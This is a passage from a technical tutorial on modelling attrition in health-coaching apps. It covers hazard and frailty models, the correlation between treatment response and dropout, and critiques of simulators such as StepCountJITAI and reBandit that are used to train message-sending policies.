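| Weighted leavers | 6 | 16 | 22 |

Weighting raises the hazard from 18.6% (13 of 70) to 22% (22 of 100) because it restores the occasional users to their proper share of the group.

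With more predictors and many weeks, the modeller fits a second regression to the person-weeks, this time for the probability p that a user's record ends in a given week. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* multiplies the weekly terms together to get each user's weight up to week t:

W = 1/(1 − p₁) × 1/(1 − p₂) × … × 1/(1 − pₜ)

It also recommends *stabilised* weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with a probability of remaining uncensored and so give more precise estimates.

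Weights change a hazard only if they differ between users. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths in hospital, introduces weighting with an example of 100 patients, of whom 80 go home before day 30. The 20 who remain each get a weight of 5. Multiplying both the deaths and the patients at risk by 5 doesn't change the death rate, although the patients still in hospital are presumably sicker than those who went home. Correcting for this difference requires knowing which of the remaining patients resemble those who left.

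The method therefore fails if the data omit a factor that makes people both disappear from observation and quit. It also fails if no users of some type remain under observation, and it becomes unstable if very few do. If only one of forty occasional users remained, that person would count as forty people. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* (2025) lists such extreme weights among the method's weaknesses, so it is worth checking the largest weights before trusting the result. If censoring depends on something unrecorded, a modeller can only calculate best and worst cases.

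### Curves with a fixed shape

A Kaplan-Meier curve stops when the data stop, and so do separate weekly constants. To run a simulator for 36 weeks on twelve weeks of data, the modeller has to assume a shape for the rest. The simplest is the exponential curve, S(t) = exp(−λt), in which the hazard never changes. The Weibull curve adds one parameter:

S(t) = exp(−λtᵏ)

If k is below 1 the hazard falls with time, if k is above 1 it rises, and if k is 1 the curve is exponential.

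Neither curve ever levels off above zero. Eysenbach's "hardcore" users suggest a different shape, in which a share π of users never leaves:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

where S₀ is the survival curve of everybody else. This is tempting when an attrition curve goes flat, but a short study can't distinguish people who never leave from people who leave slowly. A group with a weekly hazard of 1% loses only 11% of its members in twelve weeks, and 41% in a year. A gap rule can also produce a flat end by itself. A simulator with a share of permanent users would be dangerous for training, because a coach could pester those users as much as it liked and never lose one.

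### A falling hazard without any growing loyalty

Most attrition curves are steep at first and flatter later, as Springer and colleagues found in theirs. This may be habit, or it may be *sorting*, in which the people most likely to quit leave first and nobody changes. To see how far sorting alone can go, suppose that 8,000 users have a hazard of 40% every week and another 8,000 have a hazard of 5% every week:

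| | Active, 40% hazard | Active, 5% hazard | Leave this week | Group hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 3,600 | 22.5% |
| Week 2 | 4,800 | 7,600 | 2,300 | 18.5% |
| Week 3 | 2,880 | 7,220 | 1,513 | 15.0% |

The group's hazard falls by a third in two weeks and eventually approaches 5%. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) described sorting among people, animals and machines in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, and warned that assuming individuals follow the population's pattern can lead to bad policy when an intervention works through individuals.

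Sorting can also hide a change for the worse. Vaupel and Yashin observed in *The Deviant Dynamics* that, because of sorting, an individual's death rate rises faster with age than the cohort's. Similarly, an app's dropout hazard may look level from month to month even as each user becomes more likely to leave.

### The shifted-beta-geometric model

Two groups are a crude picture of how users differ. Fader and Hardie let every customer have a personal chance θ of leaving in each period, fixed for good, and let θ vary across customers according to a *beta distribution*. This is a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). A customer with a known θ survives t periods with probability (1 − θ)ᵗ. Averaging that over the beta distribution gives the group's survival curve:

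S(t) = B(α, β + t) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that most spreadsheets can handle. This is the *shifted-beta-geometric* model, and its hazard is simple:

hₜ = α / (α + β + t − 1)

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Each period a user stays is evidence that their θ is low, and it adds 1 to β. Among users who have stayed t − 1 periods, θ follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β + t − 1, and the hazard in period t is the mean of that distribution. The hazard falls every period even though each user's θ stays the same.

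Fader and Hardie fitted the model to seven years of renewal data from two groups of customers of an unnamed subscription business, then tested its predictions against the next five years. Customers still active after seven years contributed S(7) to the likelihood, just as the late joiners contribute their two weeks. For the "Regular" customers, α was 0.704 and β was 1.182, which gives hazards of 37%, 24% and 18% in the first three years. The observed hazards were 37%, 26% and 18%. By year 12, the model overestimated the share of customers remaining by 2% in this group and by 4% in the "High End" group. A quadratic curve fitted the first seven years of the High End group almost perfectly but overestimated year 12 by 92%, because it rose in later years as if lost customers had returned. A good fit to the observed weeks is therefore poor evidence that a curve will predict later weeks well.

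The beta distribution is also an assumption. A beta distribution with α = 1.06 and β = 3.64 has the same average and spread as the two groups of 8,000 above. It produces hazards of 22.5%, 18.5% and 15.8% in the first three weeks. The two-group version has the same hazards in the first two weeks and 15.0% in the third, a difference that few real datasets could detect. After twelve weeks, however, 22% of users remain in the beta version and 27% in the two-group version.

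The subscription data were also cleaner than a usage log, since a customer who does not renew has certainly left. Fader and Hardie recommend other models where a business never observes the exit, as with catalogue shoppers. Those models use the timing of past purchases to estimate how likely a customer is to have left. For an app, the missing exit dates come from a gap rule, and any error in the rule affects the estimates of α and β.

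### Telling sorting from habit

Eleven years later, the same two researchers and three colleagues relaxed the assumption that individuals never change. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, gave each customer a Weibull curve in discrete time, with a personal θ and a shape k shared by everyone:

S(t) = B(α, β + tᵏ) / B(α, β)

Each person becomes less likely to leave over time if k is below 1, and more likely if k is above 1. A Weibull curve fitted to the first four renewals, without any variation in θ, gave a k of 0.64 for Regular customers and 0.91 for High End ones, which looks like growing loyalty. Once θ could vary, k rose to 1.20 and 1.58, so the apparent loyalty had come from sorting. In the Regular group, 1.20 was not clearly different from 1, but there was reasonable evidence that High End customers were growing more likely to cancel.

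That evidence comes largely from the rise in the High End hazard from 13.1% in the first year to 14.5% in the second, before it fell. Sorting can only lower a group's hazard, so a real rise has to come from change in individuals or from outside events. The migraine app's hazard rose too, though in a sample of that size the rise could be chance. When the hazard only falls, conclusions about individual change depend much more on the assumed formulas. Fader and colleagues also tried a model with two segments, each with its own k. It put 71% of High End customers in a segment that grew more loyal and the rest in one that grew less loyal. It fitted as well as the simpler models but hardly better, so they reasonably preferred the simpler ones. A single attrition curve therefore doesn't contain enough information to determine how individuals' loyalty changes.

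A modeller still has to choose between sorting and habit as the cause. Each simulated user should keep the hazard assigned at the start if the cause is sorting, whereas the hazard should fall with every week of use if the cause is habit. Both versions produce the same attrition curve under the old coach, but they may produce different curves under a new one.

Other data can help with the choice. The easiest to collect are traits recorded at enrolment. If the hazard falls steeply for all users together but stays nearly level among people with similar motivation and past exercise, most of the fall came from sorting. Some fall will usually remain, since no questionnaire captures every difference between users. Repeated spells, in which a person uses the app, stops and returns, are better. The similarity between one person's spells shows how much users differ in a lasting way, and the modeller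 can then see whether the hazard still falls within a spell. More than half of the Carrot Rewards users who took a break came back, so such data exist, but they describe only people who return, and someone's second attempt may not be like the first.

An experiment would be more direct. Suppose an app pays a random half of its new users enough to keep them all for three weeks, then stops paying. In the example with two groups, the unpaid users have a hazard of 12% in week 4, after three weeks of sorting. The paid users have not been sorted, so their hazard would be 22.5%. If instead all users start alike and form a habit through use, the paid users have had the same three weeks to form it, so their hazard would also be 12%. However, people may quit because the money stops, which would look like sorting. Tapering off the payment or waiting a week or two before comparing the groups would reduce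 this problem.

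## Drawing simulated users whose response to coaching and tendency to leave are linked

A hazard model describes when users leave, but a simulated user also needs a treatment response, such as the number of extra steps a day that coaching produces. Each user also needs a *frailty*, an unobserved trait that raises or lowers their hazard throughout. Drawing response and frailty independently may be wrong. If the people who gain least from coaching are also the first to leave, the average response among those who remain will overstate the coach's effect.

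Take a walking programme in which half the users gain 1,000 steps a day and half gain 200, so the average gain is 600. If 80% of the first half and 40% of the second half stay to the end, the average among those who remain is

(0.8 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 733

With the retention rates reversed, it is 467. In both cases 60% of users stay, and coaching does exactly the same for each person, so the dropout rate alone is not enough to work out the size or even the direction of the error. In general,

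average gain of those who stay = average gain of everyone + Cov(G, p) / p̄

where G is a user's gain, p is that user's probability of staying, p̄ is the average of p, and Cov is the covariance. In the first case the covariance is 80 and p̄ is 0.6, which gives the error of 133 steps. If gain and staying are unrelated, the error is zero however many people leave.

*Analyzing mHealth Engagement* (Scherer, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2017) estimated an error of this kind using up to six months of app-use data from 342 people with psychotic disorders who had recently left hospital. A standard model that ignored the link between use and dropout put average use at six months at 2.9 days a week, while a model that included the link put it at 1.8. The standard model's figure was higher because most of the late data came from people who had used the app heavily all along. The lower figure is still an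 estimate, since nobody observed how much people who dropped out would have used the app had they stayed. Because the outcome was app use, which is close to the opposite of dropout, the study is better evidence for the bias than for a link between dropout and benefit.

### A correlated draw

The simplest way to link the two traits is to draw them from a bivariate normal distribution. For each user, the simulator draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and sets

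G = μ + σ_G z₁

u = σ_u (ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂)

Here G is the gain, u is the frailty, μ is the average gain, σ_G and σ_u are the standard deviations of the two traits, and ρ is their correlation. The frailty is then added to the weekly log-odds of leaving:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = aⱼ + b·x + u

A negative ρ means people who respond well tend to stay. With an average gain of 600 steps, a standard deviation of 400, σ_u = 1 and ρ = −0.5, users who gain 1,000 steps have an average frailty of −0.5, and those who gain 200 have an average frailty of 0.5. If the hazard at zero frailty is 10% a week, it is 6.3% for someone with a frailty of −0.5 and 15.5% for someone with a frailty of 0.5. The first person has a 46% chance of staying for twelve weeks, and the second has a 13% chance.

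The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose μ, σ_G, σ_u and ρ.
2. Draw z₁ and z₂ for each user, and compute G and u. Keep both fixed for that user.
3. Each week, generate the user's steps from their usual count, their gain under coaching and some random noise.
4. Compute the hazard from the log-odds, and decide by a random draw whether the user leaves that week.
5. Compare the simulated attrition curve with the real one, and adjust the constants aⱼ until they agree.

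The last step is necessary because adding frailty changes the retention curve. When every user has a weekly hazard of 10%, 28% stay for twelve weeks, compared with 32% when hazards vary around 10% with σ_u = 1.

### Shared random effects

A *joint model* fits people's outcomes over time and their hazard of leaving together. It connects the two through random effects, which are personal quantities that the model assigns to each individual. Scherer and colleagues wrote a person's days of app use in week t as

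y(t) = m(t) + ε(t)

m(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + b₀ + b₁t

where b₀ and b₁ are the amounts by which the person's starting level and slope differ from the average, and ε(t) is noise. The hazard is

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(c·w + αm(t))

where w holds age, sex and race. They estimated α at −0.26. Since exp(−0.26) is 0.77, each extra day of use a week went with a 23% lower hazard. They counted everyone with less than six months of data as a dropout, even when the project itself had ended, although right-censoring those people would have been more accurate.

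A simulator can run a joint model fitted to step counts forwards by drawing b₀ and b₁ for each new user. However, the usual version links the outcome and dropout more tightly than a simulator may need. In the standard model in *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes*, each person's outcome departs from the average by W₁(t), and their log hazard departs by W₂(t) = γW₁(t). The two departures therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, and γ only sets how much the outcome matters for leaving. A simulated user who responds badly could stay unusually long only by luck in the weekly draws.

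Adding a second, independent random effect fixes this:

u = λv + τe

where v is the user's response in standard deviations from the mean, e is an independent standard normal number, and λ and τ are the weights on them. The correlation between response and frailty is now λ / √(λ² + τ²). Setting λ = ρσ_u and τ = σ_u√(1 − ρ²) gives the bivariate normal draw again, so for fixed traits the two methods are the same model written differently.

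The random-effects form is more convenient when users come in groups. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* gives the group and the individual separate coefficients in the dropout hazard, and a modeller can set either to zero. For instance, if several clinics refer patients to a walking app, patients at one clinic might both respond well and stay long because a nurse there encourages them.

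### Copulas for traits that are not normal

Normal distributions can be awkward for gains and hazards. With a mean of 600 steps and a standard deviation of 400, about 7% of simulated users walk less because of the coach, which may not be what the modeller intended. A *copula* separates the link between two traits from the distribution of each. The simulator draws two standard normal numbers with correlation ρ, converts each to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in whatever distribution the modeller has chosen:

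G = F⁻¹(Φ(z₁))

θ = H⁻¹(Φ(z₂))

Φ converts a draw from a standard normal distribution to a percentile. F⁻¹ converts a percentile to a gain, and H⁻¹ converts a percentile to θ, the user's weekly chance of leaving. F could be a distribution with no negative values, and H could be the beta distribution that Fader and Hardie fitted to subscribers.

In this version, ρ is no longer the correlation between G and θ. If both have continuous distributions, their rank correlation is (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2), which is −0.48 when ρ is −0.5. Other copulas can concentrate the link at one end of the range. For example, nearly all of the very worst responders might leave early, while the two traits are almost unrelated among everyone else. Few usage logs contain enough information to choose between copulas, so the normal copula is a sensible default.

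### A fixed trait or a reaction to slow progress

So far the correlation has been between two traits that a user has from the start. Someone with little free time, for example, may both walk little and abandon apps quickly. But low responders could also leave because they see they are not improving, in which case a better coach could keep them from leaving.

Both explanations fit the earlier example, in which 80% of the users who gained 1,000 steps stayed and 40% of those who gained 200 did. Over twelve weeks, these rates correspond to weekly hazards of about 1.8% and 7.4%. If the hazards are fixed traits, each group keeps its own. If they depend on progress, a single equation reproduces both:

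ln(h / (1 − h)) = −2.17 − 0.0018G

Suppose a new coach raises the second group's gain from 200 steps to 600. In the trait version, 40% of that group still stay, because their hazard does not depend on their steps. In the progress version, their weekly hazard falls to 3.7%, and 63% stay. Although the two simulators produce the same results for the old coach, only the progress version predicts that the new one retains more people.

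If users leave once they reach a goal, the error is in the opposite direction. They will leave sooner under a better coach, so a simulator with fixed traits will overestimate how long they stay.

Different versions of joint models roughly match these explanations. *Investigation of 2‐stage meta‐analysis methods for joint longitudinal and time‐to‐event data* lists three ways to link outcomes with leaving: through the random effects alone, the person's current level, or the current slope. Linking through the random effects alone suits a fixed trait, while the slope is closest to what a user notices when progress stalls. But a better fit for the slope version would not prove that stalled progress makes people leave. In Scherer and colleagues' model, the whole path m(t) follows from b₀, b₁ and the average curve, so a person's "current" level largely reflects fixed traits.

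Changes within a person are more informative. If progress itself affects dropout, the same walker should be more likely to leave after three poor weeks than after three good ones. A model that links outcomes and exit only through random effects rules this out. *Bayesian pattern-mixture models for dropout and intermittently missing data* states that, in such a model of illness ratings, the ratings and the time of the last observation are independent given a patient's own starting level and slope. A higher hazard after poor weeks could still have another cause, such as an injury that stops someone both walking and using the app. An experiment could help separate these explanations by showing a random half of the app's users a chart of their progress and hiding it from the rest. If low responders who see the chart leave sooner than those who do not, then seeing a lack of progress is part of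 the cause.

### Evidence that low responders leave first

The closest digital evidence comes from Lutz, Arndt and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Predicting Patterns of Early Response in a Web-Based Intervention*. They sorted 409 users of Deprexis, a twelve-week web programme for depression, into three groups by how their symptoms changed between screening and week 4.

| | Users | Modules used | Hours of use | Questionnaires completed after week 4 |
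|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved after starting | 158 | 9.84 | 8.36 | 2.80 |
| Began improving before starting | 185 | 8.64 | 7.32 | 2.37 |
| Got worse | 66 | 8.65 | 8.33 | 2.27 |

Users who got worse completed fewer questionnaires than those who improved after starting, which fits the idea that a lack of progress discourages people. But users who had begun to feel better before they started did about as little as those who got worse, perhaps because they needed less help. These early improvers also had milder symptoms, and most received no email support, which confounds the comparison. All the differences are small. Group membership explained only another 1.5% of the variation in completed questionnaires beyond starting symptoms, and hours of use did not differ significantly. Lutz and colleagues also had to exclude 74 registered users who completed no questionnaire in the first four weeks,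 and these probably included many of the earliest leavers.

Studies of face-to-face therapy report larger gaps. In *The Roles of Early Response and Sudden Gains on Depression Outcomes*, which covers 245 patients in a trial in Goa, those who improved early attended an average of 5.53 sessions, compared with 3.76 for the others. According to *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post‐traumatic stress disorder* (2026), Scottish clinicians judged that 68 of 79 patients who completed therapy had improved, compared with 2 of 10 who dropped out. The dropout group was very small, and the clinicians were rating their own patients.

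These gaps could also arise because people who leave early receive less treatment. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, patients who did not complete therapy attended a median of four sessions, compared with eight for those who did. Improvement on a depression scale grew by about a point per session up to the seventh. Someone who leaves after two sessions will therefore tend to have improved less, even with an average capacity to benefit. If a modeller used that person's total improvement as their treatment response, the simulator would count the effect of dropout twice, by giving such users a low response and by cutting their coaching short. The response should be what a user gains while receiving a given amount of coaching.

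The reasons people give for dropping out offer some support for discouragement as a cause. *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia* (2025) found that the most prominent reasons included finding the programme unhelpful, being distracted by daily life and having difficulty resuming after a break. A user who left for either of the last two reasons might have responded well to the programme.

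### Evidence that people leave once they feel better

Psychotherapy researchers have studied the opposite explanation, called the *good-enough level*, for decades. On this view, people stay in therapy until they have improved enough, so those who respond faster leave sooner. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, examined 1,472 clients who began therapy with scores in the clinical range. They counted clients as recovered if their scores ended below that range and had improved by more than measurement error could explain. The recovery rate was 88% among clients who attended one session and 62% among those who attended twelve, and the correlation between the number of sessions and the recovery rate was −0.91. Because this correlation is based on group percentages, the link for individual clients could be much weaker.

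Whether such studies find this pattern seems to depend on which clients they include. Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature*, reviewed 15 studies with 114,123 clients in their main analyses. Pooling five correlations between treatment length and recovery gave −0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 0.36. Three of the five studies included only planned endings, where client and therapist agreed to stop or finished the planned course, and all three found large negative correlations. The other two also included clients whose type of ending was unknown, and found positive correlations of about 0.30 and 0.71. Restricting a study to planned endings removes clients who leave because therapy is not working, so those who finish early would be expected to look successful.

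Some evidence does not rely on planned endings. Gottfredson and colleagues, as described by Bone and colleagues, reanalysed data from 2,985 clients of an American university counselling centre, using a model in which symptoms and leaving share random effects. They found that faster responders were more likely to stop early, and that ignoring this link underestimated the rate of improvement by about 6.5%. This is the same bias as in the 467-step example, though much smaller.

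All nine studies in the review that compared rates of change found faster improvement in shorter treatments, but this need not mean that fast responders choose to leave. Barkham's 1996 trial, the only randomised one in the review, assigned clients to 8 or 16 sessions. After eight sessions, the 8-session group had improved more on a depression scale. Because treatment length was assigned at random, a known deadline may have made clients or their therapists work faster. Another study in the review modelled both directions of cause, with sessions improving symptoms and improvement ending treatment, and only the combined model fitted its data adequately.

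Digital programmes might show the good-enough pattern too. In *Beyond Usage Time*, Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026) point to users who used their programme heavily at first, stopped quickly and improved more than groups who used it longer. They argue that leaving can be sensible once users have learned the skills, much as Christensen and Mackinnon argued about e-attainers. Three of the four authors work for GAIA, the company behind Deprexis, which would benefit if low use were not counted as failure. Their argument is still reasonable, but a group that did well on average can include many people who left disappointed.

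### Traits that might affect both

If a single measured trait drove both response and dropout, a modeller could put it in both equations and rely less on an assumed correlation. Motivation is an obvious candidate. Yan, López-Alcalde and colleagues (2024), in *Patient motivation as a predictor of digital health intervention effects*, rated the likely motivation of participants in 27 trials of cancer apps from how each trial recruited them. The rating was associated with the apps' effect on quality of life but not with attrition. This is a weak test, because only three trials had a low overall rating, the raters often disagreed, and comparing trials may miss a link that exists among individuals. The effect on quality of life was also largest at moderate motivation, which would be surprising if motivation simply made people respond better.

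Severity of illness is no more reliable as a predictor of dropout. In *Predictors of Dropout in a Digital Intervention*, Moshe, Terhorst and colleagues (2022) studied 253 people with back pain and depressive symptoms and found that neither pain nor depression at the start predicted who would drop out of a guided digital programme. Users who reported a negative event in the week before the first module had about a quarter of the odds of dropping out compared with other users. A bad week may keep some people in a programme because they need it more. They tested many predictors without correcting for the number of tests, however, so the link with negative events could easily be a coincidence.

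### Trying a range of correlations

None of these studies measured how extra steps relate to leaving a walking app. Exits from an app are rarely planned, so the studies restricted to planned endings are a poor guide to it. It seems somewhat more likely that low responders leave first, but the evidence is too weak to fix even the sign of the correlation. A modeller should therefore run the simulator with several values of ρ, for example −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. These are the results over twelve weeks, with the same distributions as before and a 10% weekly hazard at zero frailty:

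| ρ between gain and frailty | Users who stay | Average gain, everyone | Average gain, those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 32% | 600 | 781 |
| −0.3 | 32% | 600 | 690 |
| 0 | 32% | 600 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 600 | 510 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 600 | 419 |

Users who stay have an average frailty of −0.754 in every row, and their average gain is 600 − 400 × 0.754 × ρ. All five cohorts have the same attrition curve, because changing ρ changes which users have high frailty but not how many do. Exit times alone therefore cannot distinguish the cohorts, even with unlimited data.

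A joint model can get some information about ρ from the step counts recorded before people leave, but the earliest leavers contribute almost nothing. Nearly half of the #LIFEGOALS pupils, for example, left within a week, too soon to measure a response. Measuring a gain also requires knowing how much the person would have walked without the coach. The estimate of ρ therefore depends heavily on the assumption that early leavers follow the same normal distribution as everyone else. A modeller who has such an estimate can use it as the centre of the range, but it doesn't justify dropping the other values.

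The range should also include at least one simulator in which slow progress causes people to leave, adjusted to reproduce the same logs under the old coach. In another useful case, users leave either because they see no improvement or because they have reached their goal. Low and high responders would then both leave early, while those in the middle stayed. The correlation between gain and leaving could be close to zero even though the link is strong, so setting ρ = 0 in the normal model does not cover this case.

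The modeller can then train or test the candidate policies in every version. If the same policy performs best in all of them, the unknown correlation doesn't affect the choice. If the ranking changes, the modeller should find out why before choosing, since a policy may be scoring well by losing low responders instead of helping them.

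## Making simulated dropout depend on what the coach does

If a simulated user's dropout hazard depends only on fixed traits and the week of the programme, a coach can send that user ten messages a day without making dropout more likely. A policy trained on such users won't learn to limit messages to prevent dropout. The simulator therefore has to make the hazard depend on the coach's actions, and the modeller needs some idea of how strong that dependence is.

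### Trials in which the programme affected attrition

The trial in which MoodGYM lost more people than the control group also had a third group, who used BluePages, a website with information about depression. After six weeks, 89.3% of the control group, 84.9% of the BluePages group and 74.7% of the MoodGYM group were still in the study. If each group lost people at a steady rate, the weekly hazards were 1.9%, 2.7% and 4.7% respectively. BluePages mostly involved reading, while MoodGYM involved working through modules, so the order fits the idea that a more demanding programme loses more people, although these figures count loss to follow-up rather than dropout.

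A meta-analysis of cancer-app trials found that app users had 1.66 times the dropout risk of comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.71). If 10% of a comparison group left, about 16.6% of app users would be expected to leave, with a plausible range of 10.1% to 27.1%. This is evidence that the programme affects dropout, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Both results concern whole programmes, but a coach needs to know what one more message does. A *micro-randomized trial* comes closer to measuring this by repeatedly randomising each person, for instance every evening, to receive a message or not. This design is good at measuring what happens in the next hour but less good at measuring dropout, because everyone receives a similar number of messages over the month.

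The trial of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, compared a micro-randomized group with two groups on fixed policies, one that received a reminder every evening and one that received none. In the micro-randomized group, a notification made people about 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour, and this effect did not fade significantly over 30 days. Yet the time until people stopped using the app did not differ significantly between the three groups. The fixed groups had only about a hundred users each, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Notifications may also remind some people that the app exists and annoy others into deleting it, so that the two effects cancel out.

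Other prompts have become less effective with repetition. Pulick and colleagues cite HeartSteps, a trial of walking suggestions, as an example. Some published simulators treat this decline as a cause of dropout, some treat it as a separate process, and others treat it as the only form of disengagement.

### StepCountJITAI and its disengagement risk

In StepCountJITAI, the simulated walking coach from the first section, the coach can send one of three messages each day or send nothing. One message is generic, and the other two are each tailored to a different context, such as stressed or not stressed. The context changes at random from day to day, and the coach may have to rely on an error-prone guess about it. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, and Karine and Marlin later added random variation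 between and within users.

Two quantities between 0 and 1 describe the user. Habituation, H, measures how used to messages the person has become:

H becomes 0.9H after a day of silence

H becomes min(1, H + 0.05) after any message

Disengagement risk, D, measures how close the person is to leaving:

D stays the same after a day of silence

D becomes 0.9D after a generic or correctly tailored message

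D becomes min(1, D + 0.4) after a wrongly tailored message

The reward is the number of extra steps. A generic message earns 50(1 − H) and a correctly tailored one earns 200(1 − H), plus a constant 0.1 that the user also walks on every other day. The episode ends after 50 days, or earlier if D exceeds 0.99. (In the 2023 version it ends when D reaches 1, which makes no difference in the examples below.)

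A user who starts with a risk of 0 and receives three wrongly tailored messages in a row leaves after the third. The risk rises to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1, since the rule caps the sum of 1.2. A single well-matched message between the second and third mistakes would not prevent the dropout, because it lowers the risk only to 0.72 and the next mistake still raises it to 1. Three well-matched messages there would lower the risk to 0.58, and another mistake would then raise it to 0.98, just below the threshold.

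Too many messages, however, can never make a user drop out. If the coach sends a correctly tailored message every day, H reaches 1 after 20 days and further messages add no steps, but D stays at 0 and the user remains for all 50 days. The total is about 1,900 steps, compared with about 3,300 when the coach sends a message every other day and H settles near 0.5. The simulator rewards restraint through habituation, so a policy could learn to space its messages without ever losing a user to excessive messaging.

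This may partly explain the results of Karine and Marlin's experiments. With access to the true context, methods that planned ahead reached average returns of around 3,000, while Thompson sampling, a bandit method, reached about 1,500. With an inferred context that was wrong 26% of the time, the planning methods also fell below 2,000, since a wrongly tailored message yields almost no reward and raises the risk.

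### Failures that cannot appear in StepCountJITAI

In StepCountJITAI, the disengagement risk stays the same when the coach sends nothing, so a coach that never sends a message keeps every user to the end. A policy trained there cannot learn that users leave when they are neglected, even though forgetting about the app was the most common reason for stopping in the parenting-app survey from the first section. The unchanged risk also means that a user annoyed by two bad messages on day 3 is just as annoyed after a month without any.

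The rewards are also always positive, so a coach that maximises their sum loses reward whenever a user leaves early and can never gain by driving a user away. To test whether a reward design encourages driving users away, a modeller needs either a simulator in which keeping some users can lower the coach's total reward, for example because each message carries a penalty, or a reward that averages over active users.

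Finally, there are no low responders, because the values of 50 and 200 steps are the same for everyone. The version with random variation draws a risk increment for each person, between 0.3 and 0.5 in the main experiment. Without the daily noise, a person with an increment of 0.3 remains after three mistakes in a row, and one with an increment of 0.5 leaves after two. The increment is a kind of frailty, but the simulator draws it independently of how much the person gains from coaching, which is the case ρ = 0 from the previous section. A modeller could fix this by drawing the increment and the step values jointly.

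### A study that apparently switched exits off

Karine and Marlin (2025) used the same simulator in *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* to test a message filter. Thompson sampling selected a message, and a large language model then determined whether the app should send that message, based on a note from the user such as "I twisted my ankle". In one scenario, the median total reward over the study was 919.9 with the filter and 622.5 without it. They tested the filter partly because badly timed messages may make people quit before the coach has learned their preferences.

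But according to the appendix, the experiments used an exit threshold above 1, and the risk is a number between 0 and 1. If both are true, nobody could drop out. The 2024 paper deliberately used the same setting when it plotted 30 days of simulated behaviour, and explained that the risk would then never exceed the threshold.

In the 2025 version, becoming unable to walk raises the risk by a tenth of its current value, and the printed rule has no cap. A risk of 1 could therefore rise to 1.1, which might trigger an exit, since the paper does not give the exact threshold. Even so, exits were probably off. If so, the results support the claim that the filter avoids wasted messages and the habituation they cause, but they are not evidence that it keeps people in the programme. Reporting how many simulated episodes ended early is an easy precaution. With the default settings, a policy that picks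 messages at random should lose many users, so a count of zero would reveal that exits were off.

### reBandit and users who respond less but never leave

*reBandit* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator for MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. Twice a day, the app decides whether to send a message. The reward is an engagement score from 0 to 3. In the data used to build the simulator, 0 meant that a person neither opened the app nor completed the survey.

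They started with data from 42 participants in SARA, an earlier study with a similar app, and fitted a separate model to each person. The model gives the probability of each of the four scores from things such as recent app use, cannabis use and whether the app sent a message. They then added the *dosage*, a weighted average of the messages in the last six decision points:

Q = 0.251m₁ + 0.209m₂ + 0.174m₃ + 0.145m₄ + 0.121m₅ + 0.101m₆

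Here m₁ is 1 if the app sent a message at the previous decision point and 0 if not, m₂ is the same for the decision point before that, and so on. Each weight is five-sixths of the one before it. A single message at the last decision point gives a dosage of 0.25, and six in a row give 1. After three days without a message, the dosage returns to 0.

In reBandit, a higher dosage makes low scores more likely whether or not the app sends a message this time, which is closer to a user who is tired of the whole app. In StepCountJITAI, habituation weakens the messages but does not change the user's ordinary walking. Ghosh and colleagues assumed the strength of reBandit's dosage effect. They calculated each user's dosage weight from the sum of that person's other baseline weights, used a mild and a strong version, and applied it to none, half or all of the users. With three sizes of message effect,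 this made 15 environments, each with 500 simulated trials of 120 users.

The table gives the average total score per user over 60 decision points, in the environments with the smallest message effect:

| | No habituation | Strong habituation in everyone |
|---|---|---|
| reBandit | 128.5 | 119.6 |
| One model for all users | 127.8 | 119.6 |
| Random messages, half the time | 127.8 | 110.3 |

Without habituation, the coach's actions hardly matter. With strong habituation, both learning methods do clearly better than random messages, but reBandit's personal models add no further benefit. Ghosh and colleagues point out that giving all users the same kind of habituation makes them more alike, which leaves less to personalise.

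Both algorithms are bandits, so they cannot learn that a message today reduces engagement tomorrow. Ghosh and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the app sent a message. The penalty is a tuned constant multiplied by the standard deviation of that user's past scores. This is a workable substitute for planning, but if two users' scores vary equally, the penalty is the same even when one has had no messages all week and the other has had six in a row.

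Every simulated user stays for all 60 decision points. Someone who scores 0 for a week remains available, and will recover from any number of messages if the app sends none for three days. The simulator represents declining engagement but not dropout. It can show that too many messages reduce the average score, but it doesn't train a policy to treat the last message before a person deletes the app differently from any other.

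### An engagement state that both prompts and adherence change

StepCountJITAI raises the risk only for bad messages, and reBandit counts all messages alike. Neither asks whether the user did what the message suggested. Pulick and colleagues include this. In their model, a patient has an engagement state E, which can be any number, with 0 as the level to which it returns when left alone:

E(t + 1) = φE(t) + b·r(t) + c·f(t) + noise

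P(patient follows the recommendation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E(t) + μ)))

Here r is 1 if the app makes a recommendation and f is 1 if the patient follows it. The persistence φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of today's state that carries over to tomorrow. A negative b means recommendations are a burden, and c is positive if following them builds a habit. Each type of recommendation has its own b, c and μ.

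Persistence has a large effect on the best policy. Take b = −0.6, c = 0.4 and μ = 0, so that a patient in a neutral state follows half of all recommendations. If we ignore the noise and use average adherence, the long-run results are:

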